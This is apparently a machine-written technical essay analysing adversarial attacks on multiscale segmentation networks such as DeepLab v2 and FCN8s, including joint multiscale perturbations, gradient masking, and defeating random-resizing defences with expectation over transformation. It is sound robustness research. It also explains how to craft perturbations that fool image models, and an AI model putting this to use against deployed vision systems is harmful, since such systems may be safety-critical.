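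An attack on the full-size branch alone follows the signs of the full-size gradients, so the perturbation is (+8, −8) in both pairs. The gain at full size is 8 + 24 + 16 + 16 = 64. Each pair averages to zero, so the half-size branch receives no perturbation and its gain is 0.

An attack on the half-size branch alone carries its gradients back to full size, where they become (−2, −2) and (+0.5, +0.5). These give the perturbation (−8, −8) and (+8, +8). The two pairs average −8 and +8, so the gain at half size is 32 + 8 = 40. The gain at full size is −8 + 24 + 16 − 16 = 16.

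The joint attack adds the two sets of gradients before taking signs:

$$(1,-3) + (-2,-2) = (-1,-5), \qquad (2,-2) + (0.5,0.5) = (2.5,-1.5).$$

The perturbation is therefore (−8, −8) and (+8, −8). Its gain at full size is −8 + 24 + 16 + 16 = 48. The pairs average −8 and 0, so the gain at half size is 32.

| Attack | Perturbation | Gain at full size | Gain at half size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
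| Full size only | (+8, −8), (+8, −8) | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Half size only | (−8, −8), (+8, +8) | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Joint | (−8, −8), (+8, −8) | 48 | 32 | 80 |

The joint attack achieves 75% of the best possible gain at full size and 80% of the best possible gain at half size. No other perturbation within the budget achieves a higher total gain. A real network is not linear, so the attacker has to take small steps and recompute all the gradients after each one.

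### Adding finished perturbations

A seemingly simpler method is to run a separate attack at each scale and add the resulting perturbations. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) combined attacks on different networks this way. They assumed that perturbations made for different architectures are roughly *orthogonal*, meaning that one made for network A hardly changes the output of network B. If so, adding the perturbations for A and B should fool both networks.

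Xie and colleagues added a perturbation made for a segmentation network based on AlexNet to one made for a network based on VGG. The sum reduced the first network's mIoU from 48.04 to 4.83 and the second's from 65.49 to 4.23. Each network's own perturbation had reduced its mIoU to 3.98 and 4.09 respectively, so adding the other weakened the attack only slightly. The sum had almost no effect when they shuffled its rows and columns, which means that the damage came from the arrangement of the values and not from their size.

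The orthogonality assumption also seems reasonable for distant scales of a single network, such as 50% and 100% on DeepLab v2, because iterative perturbations barely transfer between them. But adding the perturbations is difficult under a fixed limit on each pixel. Xie and colleagues set no such limit, and their perturbations were faint. Even the sum of four had a root-mean-square size of only about 1 on the 0 to 255 range. A signed attack usually pushes most pixel values close to the limit, which leaves no room for a second perturbation.

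In the four-pixel example, adding the two separate perturbations gives (0, −16) and (+16, 0), which clipping reduces to (0, −8) and (+8, 0). The gain is 40 at full size and 20 at half size, compared with 48 and 32 for the joint attack. The sum is worse at both sizes because it doesn't account for the size of the gradient at each scale. The first pixel has a gradient of +1 from the full-size image and −2 from the half-size image, once the latter is carried back to full size. The joint attack changes the pixel in the direction of the larger gradient, whereas the two separate perturbations cancel and leave it unchanged.

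To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that the gradients from $S$ scales are independent draws from the same normal distribution. A joint signed step then gives each scale $1/\sqrt{S}$ of the gain it would get from its own perturbation, which is 71% with two scales and 58% with three. Adding finished perturbations and clipping them gives 50% in both cases. Gradients at different scales are not independent, but the advantage of the joint step comes from using their magnitudes, which separate attacks discard when they take signs.

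### Summing losses or fusing scores

The update given above adds a separate loss for each scale. A joint attack can instead fuse the class scores first, then compute one loss on the fused scores and differentiate it. Arnab and colleagues used this second method. Their target network already contained three scale branches and a fusion step, so they applied the ordinary attack formulas to the whole network, and the gradient passed back through all three resizing operations.

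Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared similar options for attacking several image classifiers at once. With weights $w_k$ that add up to one, an attacker can average the classifiers' scores before the softmax ($l_k$), their probabilities ($p_k$) or their losses ($J_k$):

$$l(x) = \sum_k w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad p(x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x), \qquad J(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, J_k(x,y).$$

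Averaging the scores worked best in nearly every test. In one test, a ten-step attack on three classifiers with a budget of 16 succeeded on 99.7% of images when it averaged scores, 95.1% when it averaged probabilities and 93.8% when it averaged losses. On a fourth classifier that the attack had not used, the success rates were 72.1%, 62.7% and 63.1% respectively. Each classifier had its own weights, so the ranking may not hold for several scales of one segmentation network.

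Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the attacked networks as the training data. A perturbation fitted to one network may exploit that network's peculiarities, while one fitted to several has to rely on weaknesses they share. The same reasoning applies to fitting a perturbation to several image sizes.

### How fusion directs the gradient

Fusion determines how much of the gradient each branch receives. With $f^s_{i,c}$ for a branch's score and $g_{i,c}$ for the fused score, as before, averaging over $S$ branches gives

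$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f^s_{i,c}} = \frac{1}{S}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_{i,c}},$$

so every branch receives an equal share. Under a maximum, the branch with the highest score for that class at that pixel receives the full amount, and the other branches receive zero. The winner can differ between classes and between pixels, so one pixel may send gradient to two branches and the next pixel to only one.

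Take the pixel whose three branches score "road" at 4, 5 and 6 and "person" at 7, 3 and 2. Suppose it shows a person and there are no other classes. The table gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each score. An untargeted attack raises scores with positive derivatives and lowers those with negative ones.

| Branch | Scores (road, person) | Separate losses, summed | Fused by average | Fused by maximum |
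|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4, 7 | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.24, −0.24 | 0, −0.27 |
| 75% | 5, 3 | +0.88, −0.88 | +0.24, −0.24 | 0, 0 |
| 100% | 6, 2 | +0.98, −0.98 | +0.24, −0.24 | +0.27, 0 |

With maximum fusion, the network still labels the pixel correctly only because of the 50% branch. The attack tries both to lower that branch's score for "person" and to raise the full-size branch's score for "road". The 75% branch receives no gradient. After a few steps, another branch may have the highest score for one of the classes, and the gradient for that class then passes through that branch instead. A single-step attack cannot adjust to this change.

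Summing separate losses has the opposite weakness. The 50% branch, the only one that is still right, has the least influence on the perturbation, because the cross-entropy loss grows as a prediction gets worse. An attacker could correct this by giving fooled branches less weight, as Gu and colleagues do with misclassified pixels, or avoid it by using a targeted attack. If the target is "road" and the attack minimises the separate losses, the derivatives for "road" have magnitudes of 0.95, 0.12 and 0.02, so most of the gradient comes from the branch that is not yet fooled.

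The choice also depends on what the attacker wants to break. Separate losses count errors at every size, which suits an attacker who does not know which size the target will use. A fused loss counts only errors in the fused labels. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that when a group of classifiers averages its scores, an attacker can fool one member so strongly that it outweighs the others. They add that the effect is even stronger under a maximum, and they designed their own method of combining predictions, CrossMax, to prevent it. A perturbation computed through maximum fusion could therefore leave some branches mostly correct, but Arnab and colleagues found that theirs did serious damage at all three scales. This is probably because a branch that still gives the correct class a high score supplies the maximum for that class, and then receives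 gradient until its score falls.

Chen and colleagues' network fuses its branches with learned weights, which gives the attacker another opening. If $w_i^s$ is the weight of branch $s$ at pixel $i$ and $h_i^s$ is the value from which a softmax computes it, then

$$\frac{\partial g_{i,c}}{\partial h_i^s} = w_i^s \,\big(f^s_{i,c} - g_{i,c}\big).$$

Raising $h_i^s$ raises the fused score of every class that branch $s$ scores above the fused value. The attacker can thus change the labels by shifting weight to a branch that is already wrong, without making any branch worse. Chen and colleagues designed the weights to pass gradients so that the weights could train together with the rest of the network, and an attack can backpropagate through them too.

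### Why one perturbation can usually serve several sizes

Any perturbation of a pair of pixels has a coarse part $a$, which is the pair's average, and a fine part $b$, which is the deviation from it:

$$r = (a+b,\; a-b), \qquad |a| + |b| \le 8.$$

If resizing averages pairs of pixels, it keeps the coarse part of the perturbation, $a$, and removes the fine part, $b$. The attacker can therefore use $b$ to damage the full-size branch without affecting the half-size branch. The only possible conflict between the two scales is over which sign $a$ should have.

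But they share the budget. In the first pair of the worked example, the full-size gain is $-2a + 4b$ and the half-size gain is $-4a$. A negative $a$ increases both gains, but an attack on the full-size branch alone would put the whole budget into $b$, which affects the full-size gain twice as much as $a$ does. The joint gain is $-6a + 4b$, so the joint attack puts the whole budget into $a$. In the second pair, the joint gain is $a + 4b$, so the budget goes to the fine part, $b$.

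When resizing keeps every second pixel, as DeepLab-style networks may do at half size, the scales share even less. If the worked example keeps the first pixel of each pair, with the same gradients of −4 and +1, the sums are (−3, −3) and (3, −2), and the joint perturbation is again (−8, −8) and (+8, −8). It still gains 48 at full size, but at half size it now gains 40, the most any attack could achieve there. The attack can choose the skipped pixels to suit the full-size branch without reducing the half-size gain.

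How freely an attack can change the full-size image without changing its resized copies depends on the scales. A half-size copy has a quarter as many values as the full-size image, so at least 75% of the independent ways to change the full-size image leave that copy unchanged. At least 43.75% leave a copy at 75% scale unchanged, and at least 18.75% leave both copies unchanged. These figures hold for any linear resizing method, apart from small rounding effects.

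Besides free room, another reason to expect a joint solution is that most networks are vulnerable to perturbations well below the usual budget, so each scale can give up part of its gain. By the rough calculation, three scales with independent gradients each keep 58% of their own best gain, equivalent to a budget of about 4.6 instead of 8. Even a budget of 4 does serious damage to DeepLab v2 at full size. An untargeted attacker also has many ways to succeed, because any wrong label will do and the labels need not match between scales.

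### Where the scales conflict

The two scales conflict completely when the loss at each depends only on the coarse part of the perturbation and the gradients have opposite signs. Suppose a pair has full-size gradients of (2, 2) and a half-size gradient of −4. The half-size gradient becomes (−2, −2) when carried back to full size, and the sum is zero. Any change that raises the loss at one size lowers it by the same amount at the other, so the pair is useless to an attacker who weights the scales equally. Such pairs would give real protection to a network that processes several scales only if they dominated across the whole image, because an attacker can make up for some useless pairs with gains elsewhere.

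Conflict weakens the attack more as the budget shrinks or the number of scales grows. Using copies larger than the original image also removes the free fine detail, because ordinary interpolation usually preserves every pattern in the perturbation, so a branch that runs at 200% responds to all of it. The attacker then has to find changes that raise the loss at both sizes. Two sizes close together, such as 90% and 100%, also leave little free detail, but the network probably responds similarly to both, so their gradients should conflict less often.

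Gradients can also differ in magnitude, so that one scale determines nearly all the signs. The attacker can correct this through the weights $w_s$, for example by dividing each scale's gradient by its average absolute value before adding them. Dong and colleagues normalise the gradients of successive steps in this way because their magnitudes vary, and the same division works across scales. After each step, the attacker can also raise the weight of the scale at which the network still labels the most pixels correctly.

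Methods for attacking several networks together could also be applied to several scales. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks made without access to the target's parameters, describes AdaEA, which adjusts each network's weight according to its contribution to the attack and filters the update where the networks disagree. It also describes a method that reduces computation by attacking only one network in each step. Applied to scales, this method would need no more computation per step than a single-scale attack. In a ten-step attack on three scales, however, each scale would get only three or four steps, and later steps might undo earlier progress.

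### Writing the perturbation as a sum of resolutions

Instead of changing the sizes at which the network runs, an attacker can change the form of the perturbation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan write it as a sum of small pictures at different resolutions, each enlarged to full size:

$$r = \sum_{q} U_q(r_q),$$

where $r_q$ is a picture of $q$ by $q$ pixels and $U_q$ enlarges it by interpolation. The attack optimises all the pictures together. In their experiments they used every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224.

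The full-size component could express any perturbation by itself, so the other components only change how the optimisation reaches one. A coarse component combines the gradients of all the pixels it covers and moves those pixels together, so patterns shared by many neighbouring pixels grow faster than they would with the full-size component alone.

Suppose the full-size gradients are again (1, −3) and (2, −2), and the perturbation has an extra component with one value per pair. The gradient on each extra value is the sum over its pair, which is −2 for the first and 0 for the second. If each component takes a step proportional to its gradient, the pixels move in proportion to (1 − 2, −3 − 2) = (−1, −5) and (2, −2). The first pair now moves mostly in one direction, although the network has only run at full size. In the half-size branch, a positive average for the second pair would help the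 attack slightly, but this doesn't affect the step because the attack hasn't computed that branch's gradient.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the method on image classifiers and on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. Standard attacks on CLIP produced noise, but attacks that used all the resolutions produced images that looked to a person like what the target text described, such as a photograph of Cambridge. The coarse components had the largest pixel values, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/q$. Some of the improvement came from random noise and small random shifts of the image during the attack, which produced recognisable buildings on their own. These attacks aimed to create a new picture, so they could change the image far more than a budget of 8 allows.

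A perturbation built by summing components $r_q$ at several resolutions is likely to lose less when an image shrinks, because more of its strength lies in coarse patterns. But even if the pattern remains, the network may respond to it differently at the new size. Using gradients from each scale addresses that problem directly, and an attacker can combine the two methods by optimising the components against the losses from several scales.

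When a perturbation is a sum of components, the attacker also has to apply the budget to the total. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) adds several levels, each divided into square tiles whose pixels share one value. It clips each level separately and then multiplies it by a constant, which is larger for coarse levels because images can tolerate larger coarse changes. It aims to train better classifiers, so large changes are acceptable as long as the object stays recognisable. If three levels are each clipped to 8 and then multiplied by 1, 2 and 4, a pixel can change by as much as 56. A fair comparison with a single-scale attack at a budget of 8 requires clipping the sum to 8.

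## Multiscale and single-scale attacks compared

Arnab and colleagues ran the joint attack through all three branches of DeepLab v2 and tested the resulting perturbation at each scale separately. They compared it with dedicated attacks, which use the gradient of a single scale and face the network at that same scale. All the perturbations had a budget of 8. These are the IoU ratios after ten steps towards the least likely class:

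| Tested at | Dedicated attack | Multiscale attack, fused by maximum | Multiscale attack, fused by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 20.0 | 12.1 |
| 75% | 17.9 | 20.4 | 17.4 |
| 100% | 15.5 | 16.8 | 9.6 |
| All three scales, fused | – | 21.5 | 16.7 |

A single perturbation made with maximum fusion comes within 2.5 points of the dedicated attack at every scale. This includes the 50% scale, where a perturbation made only at 100% does almost no damage.

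The fused network keeps most of its clean IoU when an attack targets only one scale. Under maximum fusion, it keeps 99.6% for a perturbation from the 50% branch, 90.2% for one from the 75% branch and 91.9% for one from the full-size branch. Under average fusion, the figures are 95.2%, 84.9% and 87.5%. In each case, the other two branches still label most pixels correctly, and their scores usually determine the fused label.

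Attacking three scales at once weakens the attack less than the rough calculation with independent gradients suggests. That calculation gave each scale the equivalent of a budget of about 4.6. A dedicated attack with a budget of 4 leaves the full-size branch with 28.8% of its clean IoU, but the multiscale attack leaves it with 16.8%, close to what a dedicated attack achieves with the whole budget. Part of the difference may come from the number of steps, which was five at a budget of 4 and ten at a budget of 8. The rest probably comes from fine patterns that only the full-size branch detects.

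With average fusion, the multiscale perturbation does more damage than the dedicated one at all three scales. No perturbation can do more damage at a given scale than the best possible one for that scale, so the dedicated attacks must have missed the worst case. Either ten steps were too few, or moving towards the least likely class is not quite the same as minimising IoU. The multiscale attack is therefore being compared with ordinary attacks of 2017, not the strongest possible ones.

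### One-step and untargeted attacks

The multiscale attack is less reliable in the other three versions that Arnab and colleagues tried. Each cell below gives the IoU ratios at 50%, 75% and 100%, in that order.

| Attack | Dedicated attacks | Multiscale, by maximum | Multiscale, by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, untargeted (FGSM) | 37.3, 39.7, 37.7 | 60.3, 50.8, 37.2 | 48.8, 54.2, 51.7 |
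| One step, targeted | 36.4, 37.4, 35.1 | 46.0, 43.3, 33.9 | 36.6, 39.9, 36.9 |
| Ten steps, untargeted | 21.3, 20.0, 18.6 | 39.2, 34.0, 22.0 | 37.3, 44.1, 33.5 |

FGSM through maximum fusion is as strong as the dedicated attack at 100% scale but far weaker at 50%, where it leaves a ratio of 60.3 instead of 37.3. This would be expected if the full-size branch supplies most of the highest scores and therefore receives most of the gradient in FGSM's single step. Average fusion spreads the damage more evenly across scales, but the attack is mediocre at all of them.

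One step can still be enough for three scales. With a target and average fusion, the one-step attack stays within 2.5 points of the dedicated attacks at every scale. (One line of the published average-fusion results looks wrong. When the one-step targeted perturbation comes from the full-size branch, the fused network supposedly keeps 94.7% of its clean IoU, although its three branches keep only 83.7%, 61.6% and 35.1% on their own.)

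The untargeted iterative attack is the more serious exception, because adding steps does not fix the problem. Under average fusion it leaves ratios of 33.5 to 44.1 at the single scales, compared with 18.6 to 21.3 for the dedicated attacks. It also does badly against the fused network itself, which keeps 37.7% of its clean IoU, compared with 16.7% under the targeted attack. On a single branch, adding a target improves the attack by only two or three points.

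The targeted and untargeted attacks have the same budget and number of steps, so the untargeted attack is also allowed the perturbations that reduce the averaged network to 16.7%, but its gradient does not lead to them. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. It makes a network look more robust than it is and can reverse comparisons. Average fusion appears more robust than maximum fusion under the untargeted iterative attack (37.7% against 29.2%) but less robust under the targeted one (16.7% against 21.5%).

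Arnab and colleagues found a clearer case of gradient masking in networks that end with a conditional random field (CRF), a step that encourages nearby pixels of similar colour to take the same label. A version of FCN8s with a CRF gave its chosen labels an average probability of 99.1%, compared with 95.2% for plain FCN8s. When a network is that confident in the right answer, the loss is tiny and an untargeted attack has little gradient to follow. The CRF version resisted untargeted attacks noticeably better, but the two networks barely differed against targeted attacks. FGSM perturbations made on plain FCN8s even damaged the CRF version more than those made on the CRF version itself.

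It is unclear whether fusing scales hides the gradient in the same way. Averaging branches that disagree should, if anything, lower the network's confidence, so there may be another cause.

### FCN8s, with the scales added after training

Arnab and colleagues got almost the same results on FCN8s, again with maximum fusion, so multiscale training does not explain why one perturbation works at all three scales of DeepLab v2. After ten targeted steps, one multiscale perturbation leaves FCN8s with ratios of 21.9%, 20.5% and 17.5% at 50%, 75% and 100% scale, compared with 20.5%, 17.6% and 15.3% for attacks made for each scale. It leaves the fused version of FCN8s with 20.0%, while single-scale perturbations leave that version with 97.5%, 79.3% and 85.2%.

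The same weaknesses also appear here. At 50%, FGSM through the fused FCN8s leaves a ratio of 53.7, compared with 32.1 for the dedicated attack. The untargeted iterative attack leaves 38.1, compared with 23.6 for its dedicated version.

FGSM also produces the only case where attacking one of the three branches works better than attacking the whole fused network. A perturbation from the 75% branch lowers the fused FCN8s to 42.8, while one from the fused gradient lowers it only to 47.8. The middle scale has a neighbour on each side, and one-step perturbations transfer fairly well to neighbouring scales. When the attack is targeted, the fused gradient is again stronger, giving 21.1 compared with 40.0 for the 75% branch.

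### Perturbations on other architectures

Attacking at several scales does not make up for not knowing the target network's weights. Arnab and colleagues took the ten-step targeted perturbations from DeepLab v2 with a ResNet-101 backbone and tested them on three other networks, all running at full size. The last column gives the results of white-box attacks on the two FCN8s networks.

| Network tested | Perturbation from 100% | Perturbation from all three scales | White-box attack |
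|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab v2 (VGG-16) | 86.3 | 80.9 | – |
| FCN8s (VGG-16) | 84.9 | 78.5 | 15.2 |
| FCN8s (ResNet-101) | 80.3 | 74.1 | 26.4 |

Adding the smaller scales improves the attack, lowering the ratio by five or six points, but it remains far weaker than a white-box attack. With FGSM, the extra scales lower the ratio by only 0.4 points on each network. FGSM's one-step perturbations do more damage to these networks with or without the extra scales, giving ratios between 63 and 67.

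### The protection left under a white-box attack

The three-scale DeepLab v2 still does better than the same architecture running only at full size when the attacker uses the gradient of the whole fused network. The next table gives absolute IoU, with the single-scale network first in each cell. The two networks have nearly the same clean score, 73.9 for the three-scale network and 73.3 for the single-scale one. The last column gives each network's IoU under whichever of the four attacks was strongest against it.

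| Budget | Steps in iterative attacks | Iterative, targeted | Iterative, untargeted | Strongest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56.9, 65.2 | 47.3, 55.8 | 43.3, 54.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 39.6, 52.6 | 32.2, 40.9 | 32.2, 40.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 21.1, 30.2 | 22.1, 29.6 | 21.1, 29.6 |
| 8 | 10 | 11.3, 15.5 | 13.1, 20.9 | 11.3, 15.5 |
| 16 | 20 | 7.7, 9.1 | 7.5, 16.3 | 7.5, 9.1 |
| 32 | 36 | 6.3, 7.1 | 5.3, 14.0 | 5.3, 7.1 |

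(The fused network's 15.5 at a budget of 8 is 21.0% of its clean score, not the 21.5% that Arnab and colleagues give in their transfer results. Differences of up to about a point occur elsewhere in their tables as well.)

The largest gap between the networks in the two iterative columns is 13 points, for the targeted attack at a budget of 2. But that attack is the weakest of the four against the fused network at that budget, leaving an IoU of 52.6, compared with 47.9 for single-step FGSM and 40.9 for the untargeted iterative attack. An attacker can try all four and keep the strongest, which reduces the fused network's advantage to 8.7 points. At a budget of 8 the advantage is 4.2 points, and neither network produces usable labels.

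At larger budgets, most of the advantage measured under the untargeted iterative attack is not real. The measured advantage stays between seven and nine points up to a budget of 32, but at that budget the targeted attack reduces the fused network's IoU to 7.1, compared with 14.0 under the untargeted attack.

Using the single strongest attack for the whole dataset still overestimates the robustness of both networks. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) combines several attacks and selects the strongest for each image, which can only lower the scores further.

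Fusion appears to help most at small budgets, where the attacks also took the fewest steps, only three at a budget of 2. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) use 300 steps in *TsallisPGD*, and they blame slow early attacks for a mistaken belief that segmentation networks are inherently more robust than classifiers.

A lead of this kind can disappear under a longer attack. In the more recent *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, Mask2Former, a network that predicts masks rather than individual pixel labels, looked slightly more robust than its competitors after 20 steps of PGD. After 40 steps at a budget of 2/255, its mIoU on ADE20K was 0.35, while SegFormer, a transformer without that apparent advantage, had 3.8. The attack had only needed more steps to succeed against Mask2Former. The same may be true of the fused DeepLab v2, since its attacker has to find a perturbation that works on three branches.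 Running the attack at a budget of 2 for a few hundred steps would show whether it is.

### A later experiment with longer attacks

There appears to be no published repeat of this comparison on transformer networks. The nearest thing to a replication is an experiment on two convolutional ones. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, attacked FCN8s and a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, using a budget of 0.03 on a range of 0 to 1, or about 7.7 out of 255. Their untargeted attack resizes the image and its labels at random in each step, to between 50% and 150% of full size, so it covers many scales in turn rather than three at once. They compared it with an attack at a fixed size. These are absolute mIoU scores, and the clean scores at full size were 78.6 for PSPNet and 69.1 for FCN8s on Pascal VOC:

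| Network and attack | 50% | 75% | 100% | Several scales combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, fixed size | 64.0 | 56.1 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| PSPNet, random sizes | 21.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| FCN8s, fixed size | 50.7 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| FCN8s, random sizes | 10.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The results support the main finding that an attack using many image sizes produces one perturbation that works at all of them, without losing effectiveness at full size. The attack is weakest at 50%, probably because that size is at the edge of the range it samples from.

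However, the last column conflicts with the earlier results. The fixed-size attack on PSPNet lowers the combined prediction to 6.5, even though the network still works fairly well at 50% and 75%. In the experiments on DeepLab v2, a ten-step perturbation from the full-size branch left the fused network with about 90% of its clean IoU.

One possible explanation is that a long untargeted attack keeps raising the wrong scores after the labels have changed. The full-size branch would then become so confident in its errors that it outweighs branches that are still right, which is the weakness of averages and maxima that Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe. Ten steps towards the least likely class may not raise the wrong scores enough to outweigh those branches. The two experiments may also have used different scales or combined them differently.

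If confidence is the reason, combining scales gives little protection even against an attacker who ignores the smaller copies, as long as the network uses the attacked size and the attack runs long enough. The ratios of 90.2 to 99.6 for single-scale attacks on the fused DeepLab v2 would then be the result of short attacks.

### Advice for safety-critical systems

Arnab and colleagues concluded that networks with a ResNet backbone and multiscale processing, such as DeepLab v2, are preferable for safety-critical applications in the short term. In the abstract of the 2019 journal version, they still recommended choosing networks for their inherent robustness. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) repeats, in its review of earlier work, the finding that multiscale processing improves robustness.

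The advice is reasonable for choosing between two otherwise equal networks. Fusing the scales of DeepLab v2 slightly improves its accuracy on clean images, and the fused version did better than the single-scale one under all four white-box attacks at every budget. It needs roughly 1.8 times the computation. But calling the fused network inherently robust is an overstatement, because a perturbation barely noticeable on a screen reduces its IoU from 73.9 to 15.5.

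The backbone also seems to matter about as much as the scales. FCN8s with a ResNet-101 backbone is an older, single-scale design, and its clean IoU is five points lower. At a budget of 8, the strongest of the four attacks reduces its IoU to 14.2, only slightly below the 15.5 of the three-scale DeepLab v2. At a budget of 16, both networks have an IoU of 9.1. The three-scale network is well ahead only at smaller budgets (40.9 to 31.0 at a budget of 2, for example), and those results come from the shortest attacks.

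A ranking based on perturbations of the whole image may not hold for other attacks either. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) studied perturbations confined to one part of an image. PSPNet and the similar PSANet were more vulnerable to these because they use context from across the scene, which improves their accuracy on clean images but lets a local disturbance change labels far away.

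They would also want results on road scenes, because the comparison between scales used only 346 validation images from Pascal VOC. The six networks that Arnab and colleagues attacked on Cityscapes did not include DeepLab v2.

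## Random resizing as a defence and the attack that averages over sizes

If a perturbation made at one image size fails at another, a system might protect itself by picking a random size for every image. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, tried this on image classifiers. (Cihang Xie also led the work on adding finished perturbations for segmentation networks.) Their defence takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels and changes it in two steps before classification:

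1. Enlarge the image to $r$ by $r$ pixels, where $r$ is a random whole number from 299 to 330.
2. Place the result at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels, and fill the rest of the frame with zeros.

An image with sides of $r$ pixels fits into the frame in $(332-r)^2$ positions, so the number of possible patterns is

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (332-r)^2 = 33^2 + 32^2 + \dots + 2^2 = 12{,}528.$$

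The largest size is only 10% above the smallest, because a much wider range would have reduced accuracy on clean images too much. The classifiers needed no retraining within this range. Xie and colleagues selected 5,000 images that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly, so accuracy was 100% without the defence and between 97.3% and 99.3% with it.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

The first tests used three attackers. One attacked the classifier as if it had no defence. Another included a single fixed pattern in the attack, with the original image in the middle of the frame. The best informed attacked 21 fixed patterns at once, built from five sizes and five positions. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, with the defence active in every column except the first.

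| Attack | No defence | Attacker ignores the defence | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, budget 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Random resizing almost completely defeats two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, when the attacker ignores the defence. But both attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which can end up just past the point where the label flips, so a slight disturbance may flip it back. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) make a similar point in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* about an older attack of this type, which rounding the pixel values can sometimes defeat. The 96.9% is therefore little evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker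 who uses a whole budget of 8.

The defence does much worse against FGSM, which does use its whole budget. With 21 patterns and a budget of 10, FGSM leaves the defended classifier at 32.8%, about the same as the undefended one. Knowing 21 of the 12,528 patterns is therefore enough for an attacker to remove all the protection against a one-step attack. The last column comes from only 500 of the images, so small differences mean little.

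Xie and colleagues also tried the smallest possible resizing, from 330 to 331 pixels, and the classifier kept 97.8% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack. This one-pixel change disturbs most of the perturbation. With bilinear interpolation at evenly spaced points from the first pixel to the last, the step between points is 329/330, so each new pixel falls slightly further behind the old grid. In the middle of the row, a new pixel lands halfway between two old ones, so interpolation averages them and removes any alternating pattern. By the end of the row, the pattern has shifted by a full pixel. Shifts alone also matter. When the attacker covered three of the four ways to place a 330-pixel image in the frame, accuracy on the fourth was 70.2%.

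Xie and colleagues then entered the defence in a contest at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference, and came second among 107 teams. Their entry combined it with a classifier trained on perturbed images, narrowed the sizes to 310–330, mirrored images at random and averaged predictions over 30 patterns. The entry labelled 92.4% of the attacked images correctly. The trained classifier alone labelled 77.3% correctly and would have come 56th.

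The contest organisers, Kurakin and colleagues, ran every attack once and gave the resulting images to all the defences, so nobody fitted a perturbation to random resizing in particular. They write that image pre-processing in general can work against attackers without access to the model but fails once attackers know the defence.

### Expectation over transformation

Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who accounts for all 12,528 patterns, but dismissed this as "computationally impossible" because making so many patterns fail together would take an extremely long time and might never converge.

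But the attacker does not have to work through the patterns one by one. The defence draws a pattern $\theta$ at random and applies the transformation $t_\theta$, so the attacker wants the loss to be high on average over the draws. If pattern $\theta$ has probability $p_\theta$, that average is

$$J(x) = \sum_\theta p_\theta \, L(f(t_\theta(x)), y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(f(t_\theta(x)), y)\big].$$

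The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so $\nabla_x J$ is the mean gradient over all patterns. The attacker can estimate a mean from a sample. With $m$ random patterns in each step, the iterative attack becomes

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_t} L(f(t_{\theta_j}(x_t)), y)\Big)\Big).$$

The attack that averages over sizes is *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make attacks survive changes of viewpoint. For resizing, EOT uses the fixed-scale update but draws new sizes at every step.

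Suppose that the gradient for one pixel value has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across the patterns. The average of $m$ independent draws then has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The number of patterns does not appear in this formula, so adding more patterns hurts the attacker only if the gradients also become more varied. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city.

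A signed attack needs even less, because it only uses the sign of the mean. Take a rather unfavourable case in which the mean is a fifth of the standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of getting the right sign is $\Phi(0.2\sqrt{m})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| Patterns per step | Standard error | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
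| 1 | 1.00 σ | 58% |
| 10 | 0.32 σ | 74% |
| 30 | 0.18 σ | 86% |
| 100 | 0.10 σ | 98% |

If all pixel values had this ratio, the gradients for two random patterns would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, and so would point in almost unrelated directions. Gradients for sizes within 10% of each other are probably more similar than that. Even on DeepLab v2, where the 75% and 100% scales are much further apart, a perturbation made at one did some damage at the other.

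A single pattern per step may also be enough. A one-pattern step gets 58% of the signs right and 42% wrong, so it makes 16% of the progress of a perfect step, compared with 73% for a step that averages 30 patterns. But 30 one-pattern steps take the same computation as one averaged step, and together they make nearly as much progress as five perfect steps. The errors largely cancel from one step to the next as long as the steps are small compared with the budget.

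### Breaking random resizing

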